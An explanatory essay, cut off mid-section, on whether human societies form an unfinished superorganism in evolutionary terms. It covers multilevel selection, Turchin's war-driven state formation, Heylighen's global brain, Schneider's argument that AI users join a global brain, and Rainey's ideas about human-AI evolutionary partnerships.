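# Humanity as an unfinished superorganism, and whether AI could complete it

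## Why human societies are seen as a half-finished evolutionary transition

A superorganism is a whole whose parts are themselves organisms. The usual example is an ant colony, in which thousands of ants feed and defend the colony much as cells maintain a body. Some biologists and systems theorists think human societies have partly become superorganisms, and more recently other writers have suggested that artificial intelligence could play a part in what comes next.

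Several times in the history of life, units that once reproduced independently have become parts of a larger unit on which selection acts. Biologists call this an evolutionary transition in individuality. Bacteria-like cells joined to form the complex cells of plants and animals, single cells joined to form bodies, and solitary insects joined to form colonies. In *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023) use reproduction as the practical mark of such a transition. A liver cell has free-living ancestors, but its line ends with the body that contains it. Most worker ants rear the queen's offspring and leave none of their own. Human societies are seen as half-finished because people depend on millions of strangers for food, tools and knowledge but still have children of their own.

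Writers often conflate three claims about AI that build on this picture. The first is that AI supplies world society with a nervous system, which is part of the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen's idea of a "global brain". The second is that humans and AI could merge into a new evolutionary individual, a possibility the biologist Paul Rainey examines in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023). The third, more modest claim is that AI could help people deliberately select institutions for the good of the whole. The theory of the unfinished transition comes chiefly from David Sloan Wilson, Edward O. Wilson and Peter Turchin, while the claims about AI come mostly from other people.

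### Selection within groups and between groups

A group works well only if its members do things for one another, but members who do less than their share usually come out ahead of their neighbours. In *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology* (2008), the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson and the entomologist Edward O. Wilson offer an explanation for why cooperation still evolves. They start from Darwin's remark that high moral standards give a person little advantage over others in the same tribe, but give the tribe an immense advantage over other tribes. Selection acts within groups and between groups at the same time, often in opposite directions. This is called multilevel selection, and what evolves in the whole population depends on which of the two forces is stronger.

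In the early 1970s George Price derived an equation that separates them. Let W be the mean fitness of a group (the average number of offspring its members leave) and p the share of cooperators in it. Then, taken over groups of equal size:

mean fitness × change in the cooperators' share = Cov(W, p) + E(W·Δp)

The first term on the right is a covariance, which is positive when groups with more cooperators leave more offspring. The second is the average change inside the groups, with each group's change multiplied by its fitness. It is negative when cooperators become less common within their groups.

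Suppose one group of 100 people has 80% cooperators and another group of 100 has 20%. Each person's fitness is 1 plus their group's share of cooperators, minus 0.2 if they cooperate.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.48 on average |
| Offspring per non-cooperator | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.32 on average |
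| Size of next generation | 164 | 116 | 280 |
| Cooperators in next generation | 128 (78.0%) | 20 (17.2%) | 148 (52.9%) |

The share of cooperators falls within both groups but rises in the population as a whole, because the group that has most of them grows faster. In the Price equation, the between-group term is 0.072 and the within-group term is −0.032. Dividing their sum, 0.04, by the mean fitness of 1.4 gives the overall rise of 2.9 percentage points.

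The result depends on the groups having different shares of cooperators. If both start with 50% cooperators, the covariance is zero and the cooperators' share drops to 46.4%. The gain also cannot last if the groups stay separate, because cooperators keep declining as a share of each group until none remain. Members have to disperse from time to time and form new groups. David Sloan Wilson's simulations suggest that they don't have to do this often, since selection between groups could remain a significant force even when the groups lasted 10 or 15 generations.

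Bacteria behave in much the same way. Wilson and Wilson describe an experiment that Paul and Katrina Rainey published in 2003. In still liquid that is short of oxygen, one strain of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* forms a floating mat by making a polymer that takes resources to produce. Cells that don't make the polymer can still live in the mat, and they outgrow the makers until the mat weakens and sinks. The makers survive in the population as a whole only because selection between groups offsets their losses within each group.

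A transition in individuality happens when something suppresses selection within groups, so that selection between groups dominates. This goes further than the spread of one cooperative trait. An animal's body begins as a single cell, which leaves little genetic variation among its cells, and many species set aside their reproductive cells early in development. Honeybee workers police one another's attempts to reproduce. The suppression is never total. Cancer cells still multiply at the body's expense, and some genes still spread at the expense of others in the same genome.

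### The dispute over group selection

For decades most biologists thought this line of reasoning was mistaken. In 1966 George Williams agreed that adaptations for the good of a group would require selection between groups, but argued that such selection is almost always too weak to matter. W. D. Hamilton had already proposed an alternative, known as inclusive fitness or kin selection, in which a gene for helping can spread if the help goes to relatives likely to carry the same gene. By Hamilton's rule, this happens when br > c, where b is the benefit to the recipient, r is the relatedness between helper and recipient, and c is the cost to the helper. Critics argue that if this rule explains the self-sacrifice of worker ants, group selection is unnecessary.

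The reply is that the two methods are different ways of accounting for the same process. Hamilton came to this view in 1975, after reformulating his theory with Price's equation. In that version, altruists lose ground even within a family, but they spread because families with more altruists contribute more to the next generation. In the two-group example, each cooperator gives up 0.2 offspring to provide a total benefit of 1, spread over the whole group including itself. The average cooperator lives in a group with 68% cooperators, and the average non-cooperator in one with 32%. The difference, 0.36, is relatedness in the broad modern sense, even if nobody in the group is kin. Cooperation spreads because 0.36 exceeds 0.2, and the margin of 0.16 equals the gap between 1.48 and 1.32 offspring in the table.

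So the two camps no longer disagree much about the mathematics. Wilson and Wilson grant that they could restate all their claims about insect colonies in terms of inclusive fitness, but they prefer their own version because it shows more clearly that the colony is the unit of selection. Edward Wilson later took a harder line. *The evolution of eusociality*, his 2010 paper with Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita, argued that biologists could do without inclusive fitness, and more than a hundred biologists signed a rebuttal.

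The importance of close kinship is still disputed. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* gives an inclusive-fitness account, in which individuality evolves to the extent that the fitness interests of the parts coincide. The first many-celled bodies had an easy start because their cells were clones and had no conflict to resolve. If superorganisms normally evolve from parts with nearly identical genes, human societies are not following the normal route, because the citizens of a state are nothing like clones.

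Wilson and Wilson answer that kinship played "at best a supporting" role even in insects. Many colonies have several queens, or queens that mated with several males, so their workers are not unusually closely related. They give more weight to a nest worth defending and the benefits its occupants share. In humans, culture can make groups of strangers differ sharply from one another, as kinship does in other species, because a new custom can quickly become the majority's behaviour, whereas a new gene starts out rare in its group. An essay from ProSocial World (2017), an organisation that David Sloan Wilson co-founded, goes further and suggests that multilevel selection may be the only workable account of cultural evolution, because kin selection has no real counterpart there. That claim is about what future models will achieve, so the evidence from insects cannot settle it.

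Opinion in the field has moved toward accepting multilevel selection. *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review* (2026) surveys the published evidence for selection at several levels, and Turchin, in *The Controversy over Multilevel Selection*, estimates that only a minority of evolutionary scientists still reject the idea outright. But the rest include those who accept little more than the mathematics, because they think multilevel selection is valid but unimportant since "kin selection does all the work".

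### Why the human transition looks incomplete

Wilson and Wilson place the start of the human transition among early foragers, who kept would-be bullies from dominating their groups. This reduced differences in fitness within each group, so selection between groups became a powerful force. In *Multilevel cultural evolution*, Wilson, Madhavan and colleagues (2023) describe how members of small societies maintain such control by watching one another closely. They respond to offenses first with gossip and ridicule, and in extreme cases expel or kill the offender. Punishing is itself a service to the group, but it demands little of the punisher, so it can evolve where more demanding kinds of help could not. Naked aggression is over 100 times more frequent among chimpanzees than in small human communities. On this view, moral feelings play roughly the same role in a human group as policing does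 in a beehive.

In ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, David Sloan Wilson writes that the human transition "was not complete", since selection within groups is restrained but continues. The biologist Stephen Stearns had already asked whether the transition had halted, in *Are We Stalled Part Way Through a Major Evolutionary Transition* (2007). The plan for his later book, *Hierarchical Selection and the Human Condition*, describes a pervasive tension between individual and group interests, and connects the problems it causes with the move from small groups of close relatives to large, dense populations of distant ones. Unlike slow progress, a stall implies that the opposing forces are roughly in balance and that the transition will not necessarily go further.

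The two Wilsons agreed about the theory but drew different conclusions. David Sloan Wilson thinks the same logic applies at any scale. In *Ten Thousand Years of the Third Way* (2023), a conversation with Turchin, he calls society as an organism "a scientific fact" wherever the society is a unit of selection, and uses poultry breeding to show that people can choose the unit. Breeding from the best layer in each group favours hens that lay at their neighbours' expense, so breeding from the best groups yields more eggs. Wilson and colleagues extend this to the whole planet. They argue that although the Earth has no rival planet to compete with, people can make its welfare the target, try out different policies and copy those that work. They do not expect this to happen by itself, because a system of agents who each pursue their own strategy can work badly as a whole, however interconnected it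 is.

In *The Social Conquest of Earth* (2012) and *The Meaning of Human Existence* (2014), Edward Wilson described the conflict between selfish and virtuous impulses as a lasting part of being human rather than a stage on the way to something else. He traced the selfish impulses largely to individual selection and the virtuous ones largely to group selection. He thought society would dissolve if individual selection won completely, and that people would become something like giant ants if group selection did. People who hope to finish the transition, with or without AI, can draw on David Sloan Wilson's theory, but they also need to answer Edward Wilson's warning.

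### Turchin on war and the growth of states

Neither account so far explains why people who lived in small bands 10,000 years ago now live in states of many millions. Genetic evolution is too slow to have caused that change in so short a time. Peter Turchin's *Ultrasociety* (2015) explains it by war between societies, which selected for institutions that hold large groups together. This is cultural multilevel selection, which acts on socially learned traits and institutions instead of genes. Societies differ in how they govern themselves, tax and worship. Larger and more cohesive ones tend to win wars, and their institutions spread as they absorb rivals or rivals imitate them.

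The opposing force comes from inside a society. In *Multilevel Selection II*, Turchin gives the example of a provincial ruler who would rather keep the province's taxes than send them to the capital. If most provincial rulers reason this way, the king cannot coerce them all and the kingdom falls apart. This happened to Charlemagne's empire in the ninth century, which split first into units the size of France and Germany, then into duchies, then into counties and sometimes single castles. The Capetian kings reunited France in the reverse order, beginning with the castles around Paris. Turchin sees these layers as traces of how large states evolved, by repeated mergers of smaller units.

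Turchin argues that war also explains why rulers became less despotic. The first large states had god-kings and human sacrifice. After about 1000 BCE, horse-riding and iron weapons made warfare across Eurasia more intense. Gross inequality undermines cooperation, so states that curbed its worst forms were more likely to survive. These states could still fall into civil war if too many ambitious people competed for too few positions of power and split the ruling class. In this theory, such a conflict is a case of selection within the group again outweighing selection between groups.

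Turchin and many collaborators have tested the theory with Seshat, a databank of past societies they began in 2011. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse, Gavrilets and colleagues, 2022) compared more than 100,000 combinations of 17 possible predictors drawn from the major theories of how complex societies arise. The best-supported model combined rising agricultural productivity with new military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry.

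This is good evidence against theories that leave war out, but less direct evidence for multilevel selection. According to *blossoms through time*, a Complexity Science Hub graphic based on the study, the variety and sophistication of a society's weapons served as a proxy for the intensity of conflict between societies. A link between weapons and large states would also appear if strong armies conquered their neighbours and held them down by force, even if the more cooperative side had no advantage. Turchin does not deny this use of force. The summary of *The Great Holocene Transformation* (Turchin, 2025), the book that brings this work together, attributes both oppression and welfare-enhancing institutions to competition between societies. *Tempo and Mode in Cultural Macroevolution* (Turchin and Gavrilets, 2021) counts cultural exchange and selective imitation, as well as war, among the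 ways societies change one another.

The 2025 book calls the rise of states a "Major Evolutionary Transition" as important as the appearance of multicellular life. That term is broader than a transition in individuality because it also covers new ways of passing on information, such as language. Societies could therefore have undergone a major transition without becoming individuals. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (Nejad Kourki, 2025) takes roughly this position, on the grounds that societies typically do not reproduce as organisms do.

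*Multilevel Selection in Cultural Macroevolution*, a 2026 paper by Turchin, concludes that the theory's major predictions "enjoy substantial empirical support". Much of that support comes from the Seshat database, which is used in six of the eight quantitative studies of social complexity listed in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*. Outside historians have rarely scrutinized Turchin's work. When the Stanford historian Walter Scheidel checked who cites Turchin's 2003 book on why states rise and fall, only one of the 20 most recent works was a history paper.

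*Toward a New Universal History?* (Scheidel, 2026) is an essay on Turchin's 2025 book. Scheidel had praised *Ultrasociety* as a "tour de force", and he says the essay does not judge the substance of the new book. He is impressed that a single dimension captures 79% of the variation in complexity among 536 past polities, and that a simple simulation by James Bennett reproduces much of the pattern of state formation in Africa and Eurasia over 3,000 years. But he objects that the theory misses causes that work over shorter periods, and that it does not easily explain how the Incas built a vast and diverse empire without the cavalry that matters so much in Eurasia. Turchin points to llamas, but Scheidel thinks they do little to explain an empire of that size.

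## The global brain: Heylighen's model and its revision for modern AI

Peter Turchin's theory explains how war could build states of many millions of people, but not how a planet-wide society, which would have no rivals, could function as a single unit. Writers on the global brain look to communication for an explanation. They define the global brain as the network of people, computers and the links between them, and regard it as the nervous system of world society.

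Parts of the idea are older than computers. In the late nineteenth century the philosopher Herbert Spencer declared that society is an organism, though one without a brain, since all its members think and feel. In 1938 H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a permanent encyclopaedia open to everyone. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin wrote of a "noosphere", a web of thought and communication around the Earth. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen traces his own approach to the computer scientist Valentin Turchin. In 1977 Turchin coined the term "metasystem transition" for the evolution of a new, higher level of control, and predicted that people would one day form a "superbeing" by linking their nervous systems directly. His son, Peter Turchin, has a separate theory about competition between societies. Control can move up a level even if selection does not, so a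 global brain could exist without being a new evolutionary individual.

### A society that produces its own parts

*The Global Superorganism* (Heylighen, 2007), the fullest version of the model, begins by defining life without reproduction. Heylighen points out that nobody would call a childless aunt lifeless. The definition comes from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who called a system autopoietic, or self-producing, if its processes keep making the components that carry them out. A cell does this when it builds and recycles its own molecules. Society also produces its own parts, because people use tools to raise other people and to make more tools.

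Heylighen applies the concept of autopoiesis only to world society, because every country depends on people, goods and knowledge from outside. Maturana and Varela would restrict the concept to biological organisms, and their original definition requires a system to make its own boundary, as a cell makes its membrane. Heylighen answers that a hermit crab is still alive even though it uses a shell it found, and that the atmosphere and the Earth's crust protect society in the same way. He also concedes that society depends on wood and fossil fuels that plants produced, so he treats autopoiesis as a matter of degree. This weakens his reason for excluding countries and large firms, which also produce many of their own parts.

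Heylighen then turns to a list of functions that the systems theorist James Grier Miller drew up in 1978 for all living systems. Some process matter and energy. In society, mines and farms take in raw materials as a mouth does, refineries digest them, roads and pipelines act as blood vessels, and sewers and chimneys remove the waste. The others process information, and Heylighen adapts these slightly and asks how far computer networks had taken them over by 2007.

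| Function | In an animal | In society | On the network in 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Sense organs | Reporters, researchers | Marginal, e.g. web cameras |
| Decoder | Perception | Experts, politicians, public opinion | Marginal, e.g. finding patterns in customers' orders |
| Channel and net | Nerves | Communication media | Well developed |
| Memory | Neural memory | Libraries, schools | Well developed |
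| Associator | Learning at synapses | Scientific discovery, social learning | Prototypes |
| Decider | Higher brain functions | Governments, markets, voters | A few examples, e.g. price comparison |
| Effector | Nerves that activate muscles | Executives | Marginal, e.g. remotely controlled robot arms |

The match is weak evidence that society is an organism. Miller used the same list for organs and communities, which Heylighen does not count as organisms. Any large organisation that lasts, such as a hospital, has to take in supplies, store records and make decisions.

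### Markets, friction and the need for a brain

The model's account of control comes from William Powers, who explained behaviour as a continual attempt to bring what an organism perceives closer to its goal. Heylighen argues that a market does this with nobody in charge. When a commodity runs short, its price rises, so producers make more of it and the price falls again. The goal is to satisfy demand, and the price shows how far supply is from doing so.

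Heylighen does not think markets are enough, because governments have to deal with pollution and speculative bubbles. The goal of meeting demand is also flawed, because demand includes only what people can pay for, so a market can meet it while many people go without. The warning from David Sloan Wilson and his colleagues about agents who each pursue their own strategy also applies to markets.

In Heylighen's model, society needs a better nervous system because technology reduces friction, meaning whatever slows the movement of goods, people, money and messages. He compares events to a row of billiard balls, each hitting the next. With less friction, the motion travels further. A poor harvest in one country can now affect production in a second, share prices in a third and jobs in a fourth. Low friction helps prices adjust, but it also speeds up epidemics, computer viruses and stock-market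 panics. People and institutions therefore have to keep track of more events in more places, and Heylighen infers a growing selective pressure for better information processing. His example is blood circulation, which let microbes travel faster through the body until white blood cells evolved to stop them.

The comparison with blood is imperfect because there is only one world society. Animals with poor defences died and better-defended ones survived to reproduce, but if world society's defences fail, no rival can take over. Heylighen relies instead on competition among its parts. He thinks that once people specialise, a society evolves mainly through firms, agencies and workers adapting to one another's needs, rather than through individual or group selection. This rewards them for supplying what their customers want. It may also produce systems that protect the whole, but this isn't guaranteed.

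The claims about friction are also hard to test, because they can explain both stability and collapse and so don't predict much. In March 2007 Heylighen suggested that low friction might explain the low inflation and "surprisingly stable growth" of the time. A global financial crisis began within months, but it doesn't refute the model, because he had also warned that low friction makes speculation more dangerous.

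### How the network was to learn and think

In 2007 the web already stored and carried information well, but people made its links by hand and missed most of the relevant pages. Heylighen and his student Johan Bollen proposed applying Hebb's rule from neuroscience, by which neurons that fire in close succession become more strongly connected, to web pages. Each time someone read page B soon after page A, the link from A to B would grow stronger, and links that few people used would fade. If many readers went from A to B and then to C, the software would eventually link A directly to C.

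The network could then use these links to answer questions, by a process known as spreading activation. A program activates the concepts in the question, and each of them activates its neighbours in proportion to the strength of the link:

activation of concept j = sum over active concepts i of (activation of i × strength of the link from i to j)

In Heylighen and Bollen's prototype, the words "building", "work" and "paper" together brought up "office". Suppose, with invented numbers, that each word starts with an activation of 1 and that their links to "office" have strengths of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. "Office" then receives 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.5. If "brick" is linked only to "building", it receives less, even if that link has a strength of 0.8. The program can therefore find a suitable concept even when the user doesn't know the right keyword.

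Automating decisions was harder. Search engines could already rank pages by how many authoritative pages linked to them, and shopping programs could find the lowest price. But Heylighen wanted the network to plan and carry out a whole series of actions. He imagined that someone might only have to think "It's time to go home" for software to choose, send and pay for a cab. He wrote that high-level intelligence on the network "does not even require sophisticated artificial intelligence programs", because it would emerge from the combined behaviour of the users.

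Language models also learn associations from people, but in a different way. Heylighen (2026) explains in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that they learn to predict the next word in billions of human-written texts, and that training strengthens the connections that lead to good predictions. Developers then freeze the connections. A model can refer back to earlier parts of a conversation, but the conversation does not change its connections, so one user's discovery reaches other users only if developers later train on it. The learning web, by contrast, would have changed with every reader. Search tools narrow this gap by letting a model look up what people have published since its training, but today's models still fall short of the self-updating shared memory in the 2007 design.

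AI has gone further than that design in making decisions, so sophisticated AI turned out to matter a great deal for this part of the global brain. Agents, programs that use a language model to plan and act over many steps, can now break a goal into tasks, write the software they need and take actions online.

### How literally to take the model

Heylighen is concerned with whether it is useful to treat society as if it were an organism, and does not claim that it is a superorganism in the strict sense. In 2007 he wrote that society is probably more like a sponge or slime mould than an ant nest, because the cells of a sponge can survive alone as well as together. He accepts that a simpler theory of globalisation could explain most of the same trends, but thinks his model makes more specific predictions. These include an immune system for computers, a web that learns new associations by itself,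 and an automatic delivery network, perhaps in tunnels under cities. He expected most of these developments within 10 to 20 years, and wrote that if several predictions failed, that would be reason enough to abandon the model.

Nearly 20 years later, Heylighen's predictions about computing have done better than those about physical and social integration. Recommendation systems and language models learn associations from what people read and write, and security software looks for unusual behaviour as well as known viruses. But tunnels have not replaced delivery vans, and the world is not close to the consensus on values and standards that he predicted. This suggests that people have become better connected without becoming much more like the parts of one organism.

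Part of the reason may be the free-rider problem, which Heylighen and the social scientist Donald Campbell examined in a 1995 paper. They concluded that people did not yet form a superorganism and would find it hard to become much more integrated, according to Principia Cybernetica Web's *References on the Global Brain / Superorganism*. They suggested that conformity could help curb free riding. In a group whose members imitate one another, a free rider is usually alone and comes under strong pressure to follow the majority's rules. Groups with more cooperative rules then outcompete the rest. Heylighen expects cooperation to spread to ever larger groups as communication does.

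But conformity can preserve a harmful rule as easily as a helpful one, so this argument relies on competition between groups to favour the helpful rules. If communication merges all groups into one, that competition ends. Heylighen also argues that free-riding is less of a problem online, since sharing knowledge does not use it up and people who contribute often gain from others' corrections. Wikipedia is his main example. This is a good argument about information, but it does not extend to taxes or carbon emissions, where people who don't do their share still gain at others' expense.

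### Heylighen on today's AI

Heylighen still expects a global brain. His university page, *Francis Heylighen*, describes humanity as going through a metasystem transition towards one. In *Glimpsing the Global Brain* (2021), he and David Sloan Wilson consider whether people could become neurons in a planetary brain. He returned to the subject in 2026 in his newsletter, *The Self-Organizing Universe*, where the subtitle of one post describes people's role in the age of AI as growing information instead of consuming it.

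Heylighen's 2026 paper gives AI a limited role. An AI system does not produce its own components or look for the energy it runs on. If the electricity failed, it would stop until the data centre's staff restored it. Its goals come from its users. He concludes that AI has no drive of its own to survive or dominate, although it could harm people while pursuing a user's goal.

This fits the 2007 model, in which no part of society is fully self-producing, so AI can serve as an organ of society without being alive. But it is harder to reconcile with the idea of one brain, because Heylighen derived the network's goals in 2007 from the public's combined demand, whereas each user sets a language model's goal. Using AI for their own ends does not by itself give millions of people a common purpose.

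### Schneider's Global Brain Argument

The philosopher Susan Schneider has rebuilt the idea around modern AI. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, finds the earlier writers too utopian. She does not claim that the whole internet will become one mind, or that a global brain would be conscious. She completed the paper in January 2025, and it appeared online a year later. Her argument runs as follows:

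1. AI keeps improving until at least one system is "hyperintelligent".
2. One or more hyperintelligent systems form a global brain.
3. People become two-way nodes in a global brain by connecting to it.
4. If premises 1 to 3 hold, these people become part of a global brain.

The conclusion is that people who connect in this way become part of a global brain.

Hyperintelligent systems include superintelligent ones, which would outdo people at everything, and "savant" ones. A savant system has general abilities and far exceeds people in some respects, but makes mistakes that most people don't, such as inventing facts. Schneider thought the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 already met this standard, and today's much stronger models make premise 1 hard to dispute.

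Premise 2 depends on Schneider's definition of a global brain as a hyperintelligent system that draws on a large amount of internet content, has many of the abilities of a human brain, such as memory and prediction, and includes nodes. It is also a complex adaptive system, meaning that its parts adapt to one another and produce behaviour nobody planned, as in an economy or a flock of birds. A global brain is "leashed in" if an organisation controls it and "autonomous" if it sets and pursues its own goals. Schneider's main example is Google's parent company, Alphabet, whose search, email, maps and translation services increasingly work as one system. She is not sure whether a global brain exists yet, partly because governments may run secret systems, but she expects one within five to ten years. She also worries that systems from rival companies could combine into something nobody controls.

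In premise 3, a node is any concrete thing that supplies information or computes something for the system. A camera that films a beach only sends information, so Schneider calls it a u-node, for "unidirectional". A person on social media is a d-node, or dynamical node, because information flows both ways. The platform records what holds the person's attention and adjusts what it shows, and this affects what the person does next. A phone is enough to make someone a d-node, though brain implants would create a closer connection.

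### From using a network to being part of a brain

The argument relies heavily on premise 4, which Schneider does little to defend. Two-way feedback is very common, and it doesn't by itself make someone part of a brain. Someone who turns down the heating when a room gets too warm is in a feedback loop with the heating system, and a shopper with a loyalty card is in one with the supermarket.

Schneider's discussion of the "extended mind" makes the problem clearer. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed that a notebook can literally be part of its owner's mind. Critics reply that people take in the contents of a notebook or laptop through their senses, which they consider too loose a connection. Schneider is inclined to agree about laptops, though she thinks future brain implants could qualify. She adds that a person can be a d-node without having an extended mind.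 But if the connection is too loose to make the laptop part of the person's mind, she needs to explain why it is close enough to make the person part of the network's brain.

Schneider could answer that the parts of a complex system don't need close connections. People are part of an economy even though they deal with most of it only through prices. This is fair, but it shows only that users belong to something like an economy, as they did before AI. To call the system a brain, one would also want evidence that it combines what its members know in pursuit of some goal. If an organisation controls the system, the goal belongs to that organisation. An autonomous system would have its own goal, but Schneider does not claim to have identified one.

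She also accepts that users cannot tell where one network ends and another begins, or how many global brains they belong to. A neuron belongs to one brain and cannot leave it, whereas a person can use several companies' services and log off from all of them. In her view, markets, regulation and the cost of computing would shape a global brain, so it would not evolve by Darwinian selection. Her conclusion could therefore be true even if humanity were no closer to the evolutionary transition that David Sloan Wilson describes.

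### Whether such a brain needs people

In Heylighen's 2007 design, the network learned by following what people read. Schneider's definition requires nodes, but they could all be machines. AI can now do much difficult thinking without people, and Schneider describes teams of language models that form a "digital workplace" and pursue a goal such as writing a scientific paper. Suppose a much larger team of 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on an open problem in mathematics and found a proof. That would equal about 100 years of continuous work by one agent.

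In such a case, people would still have posed the problem, developed the theory around it and supplied the computers, but the agents would do most of the reasoning that followed. AI would take over much of the work of the associator and the decider on Miller's list. If this became normal, society could gain a far more powerful nervous system without people becoming anything like its neurons.

Mathematics suits AI because the goal is clear and a computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language. No program can check in the same way whether a tax is fair or whether a city should accept a given risk of flooding, because the answers depend partly on what people value. A global brain that served society would therefore still need people to set its goals, even if AI did the thinking.

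## Whether society, or humans together with AI, could become a new individual

Unlike a global brain, a new evolutionary individual has to be something that natural selection acts on. Such individuals would have to form a Darwinian population, which means that they must differ from one another (variation), their offspring must resemble them (heredity), and some must leave more offspring than others because of their traits (differential reproduction). Heylighen's definition of life leaves out reproduction, so a society could be alive in his sense and still not meet these conditions.

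Honeybee colonies pass this test. As Rainey explains in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, they vary and reproduce, and new colonies resemble the old ones because each colony descends from a single queen. It is much harder to say what a country's offspring would be.

### Twelve thousand years of growing societies

Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, looked for signs of a transition in archaeological and historical records. He and a colleague, Shavit, had already compared the origins of many-celled bodies and insect colonies, and found three changes in both: the number of parts grew enormously, the parts specialised, and they lost the ability to survive and reproduce on their own. Carmel then applied these measures to human societies, using only the largest polity (a tribe, city-state, kingdom or empire) at each date over the last 12,000 years.

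| When | Largest society | People | Known occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15,000 years ago | Forager tribes | Hundreds | 2–4 |
| 15,000–12,000 years ago | Network of Natufian villages in the Levant | A few thousand | No clear increase |
| 5,800–5,100 years ago | Uruk in Mesopotamia | About 40,000 in the city | More than 10 |
| From 5,100 years ago | Egypt under one king | 0.9 million, later 1.6 million | More than 60 |
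| From 2,500 years ago | Persian Empire, later Rome and others | Tens of millions | Several hundred in Rome |
| Today | China | More than 1 billion | 5,412 on a US government list |

The largest societies grew by seven orders of magnitude, from hundreds of people to billions. World population grew only from a few million to about 8 billion, so the largest societies now hold a far greater share of humanity than before. The growth looks steadier than it was because Carmel records each new high and leaves out the collapses. The counts of occupations also come from very different sources, since archaeologists rely on art and texts for ancient cities, while modern officials compile detailed lists.

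The evidence on separation is weaker. A few members of a forager band could leave and start a new one, and a small party of Polynesian farmers settled Rapa Nui (Easter Island). Once people specialised, no small group had all the skills it needed, so Carmel judges that leaving society altogether became nearly impossible after the first city-states. But he has no data on how often people broke away in the distant past. He infers the change from specialisation, so it isn't separate evidence.

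In bodies and insect colonies, the first division of labour is between parts that reproduce and parts that don't, and it appears in groups of only hundreds. Human societies, by contrast, develop other kinds of specialisation once they exceed a few thousand people, but have not developed a reproductive division of labour even among billions.

Carmel also predicts that, as the transition proceeds, society will control its members more closely, meet more of their basic needs and win a larger share of its conflicts with them, and that population size will depend less on climate. He suggests tests for some of these predictions, such as counting new regulations each year or surveying the outcomes of trials between the state and individuals, but he did not carry them out. Even if all four came true, the results would be hard to interpret, because any state that became richer and better organised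 might change in the same ways.

Nejad Kourki questions the prediction about control on historical grounds. The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow have argued that some of the earliest cities, in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine, functioned without much top-down control. If they are right, a society can become more complex without increasing control over its members.

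### Whether societies reproduce

Nejad Kourki's main objection is that people can depend on their society to survive even if the society has no offspring. The argument draws on the biologist Daniel McShea, who distinguishes three ways of succeeding under selection. A microbe can outlast its competitors by lying dormant, an aspen can spread across a hillside, and an organism can leave more offspring than others. McShea thinks only reproduction builds complex adaptations, because having many offspring tests many variations at once.

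Societies mostly persist or grow rather than reproduce. An empire that conquers its neighbour grows, but as the philosopher Kim Sterelny remarks, "large trees are not thereby fitter for having more cells". This is a problem for Turchin's theory, in which successful states absorb their rivals. If societies seldom reproduce, selection among them has had few chances to build elaborate institutions.

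Carmel's 2023 paper already gave an answer, taken from the biologist Eva Jablonka. A biological transition works by changing genes, so it needs some of the new individuals to leave more offspring than others. But people can change their behaviour within a lifetime and copy strangers as well as parents, so a society can become more complex without any society being born or dying. On this view, we should expect a cultural transition to lack a reproductive division of labour.

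This explains how societies could have become complex, but it does not show that they became units of selection. It also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because the clearest difference between societies and organisms no longer counts as evidence against it. Dinah Davison and Richard Michod try to avoid the problem by looking for a different kind of individual. They propose that selection acts on bundles of traditions, such as the toolmaking and butchery that hunting large animals requires. Nejad Kourki replies that traditions are more like the traits of an individual than like an individual.

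Nejad Kourki has the better case on the strict test, though nobody knows how far societies fall short of it. Some societies have reproduced, as when Greek cities founded colonies around the Mediterranean. McShea admits that his judgement is impressionistic, because researchers lack comparable figures on how often societies and organisms reproduce, grow and die out. David Sloan Wilson can still call society an organism because he uses "unit of selection" more broadly, to include groups that affect their members' success without reproducing as wholes.

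### How outside conditions can create an individual

Rainey also thinks human societies fail the test. He compares one society's expansion at another's expense to grey squirrels replacing red ones in Britain. In his thought experiment, for groups of people to pass, a regime would have to assign everyone to a group, forbid them to leave or to have children with outsiders, and split the groups that met some target so that they replaced those that failed. Groups would then vary and reproduce, but only while the regime enforced the rules, since individuals would gain by breaking them. The groups could sustain themselves only if they had something like a queen bee, a prospect Rainey calls "truly horrific".

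Rainey sees better prospects for a partnership between unlike parts, such as the two kinds of microbe that merged to form the complex cell. The main difficulty is heredity, because the next generation has to receive both partners together. His solution is "ecological scaffolding", in which something outside the partnership supplies the missing conditions at first.

Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell demonstrated this with *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, the species that forms the floating mats. They put equal numbers of red-glowing and green-glowing cells into 60 small wells, so that each mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 wells closest to yellow and started two new wells from each, using about 100 cells per new well. After 35 rounds, yellow communities remained. When they chose wells at random instead, the green cells, which grow faster, took over every well.

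Selection between wells had overcome selection between cells. But the experimenters carried out the wells' reproduction, which real partners would eventually have to manage themselves. Mathematical models suggest that cells could evolve interactions that keep the mixture stable after the experimenters stop intervening, though this experiment did not reach that stage.

### Three ways AI could join with people

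In biology, the partners in such a merger usually start out as separate lineages. Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) considers a partner that arises from the other's own lineage. For example, Tasmanian devils suffer from a facial cancer that began in the cells of one animal and now spreads between animals as a separate evolving population. That cancer harms its hosts, but Rainey suggests that something a lineage produces could also become part of how that lineage reproduces. AI is a human product, and he describes three ways it might become part of how humans reproduce.

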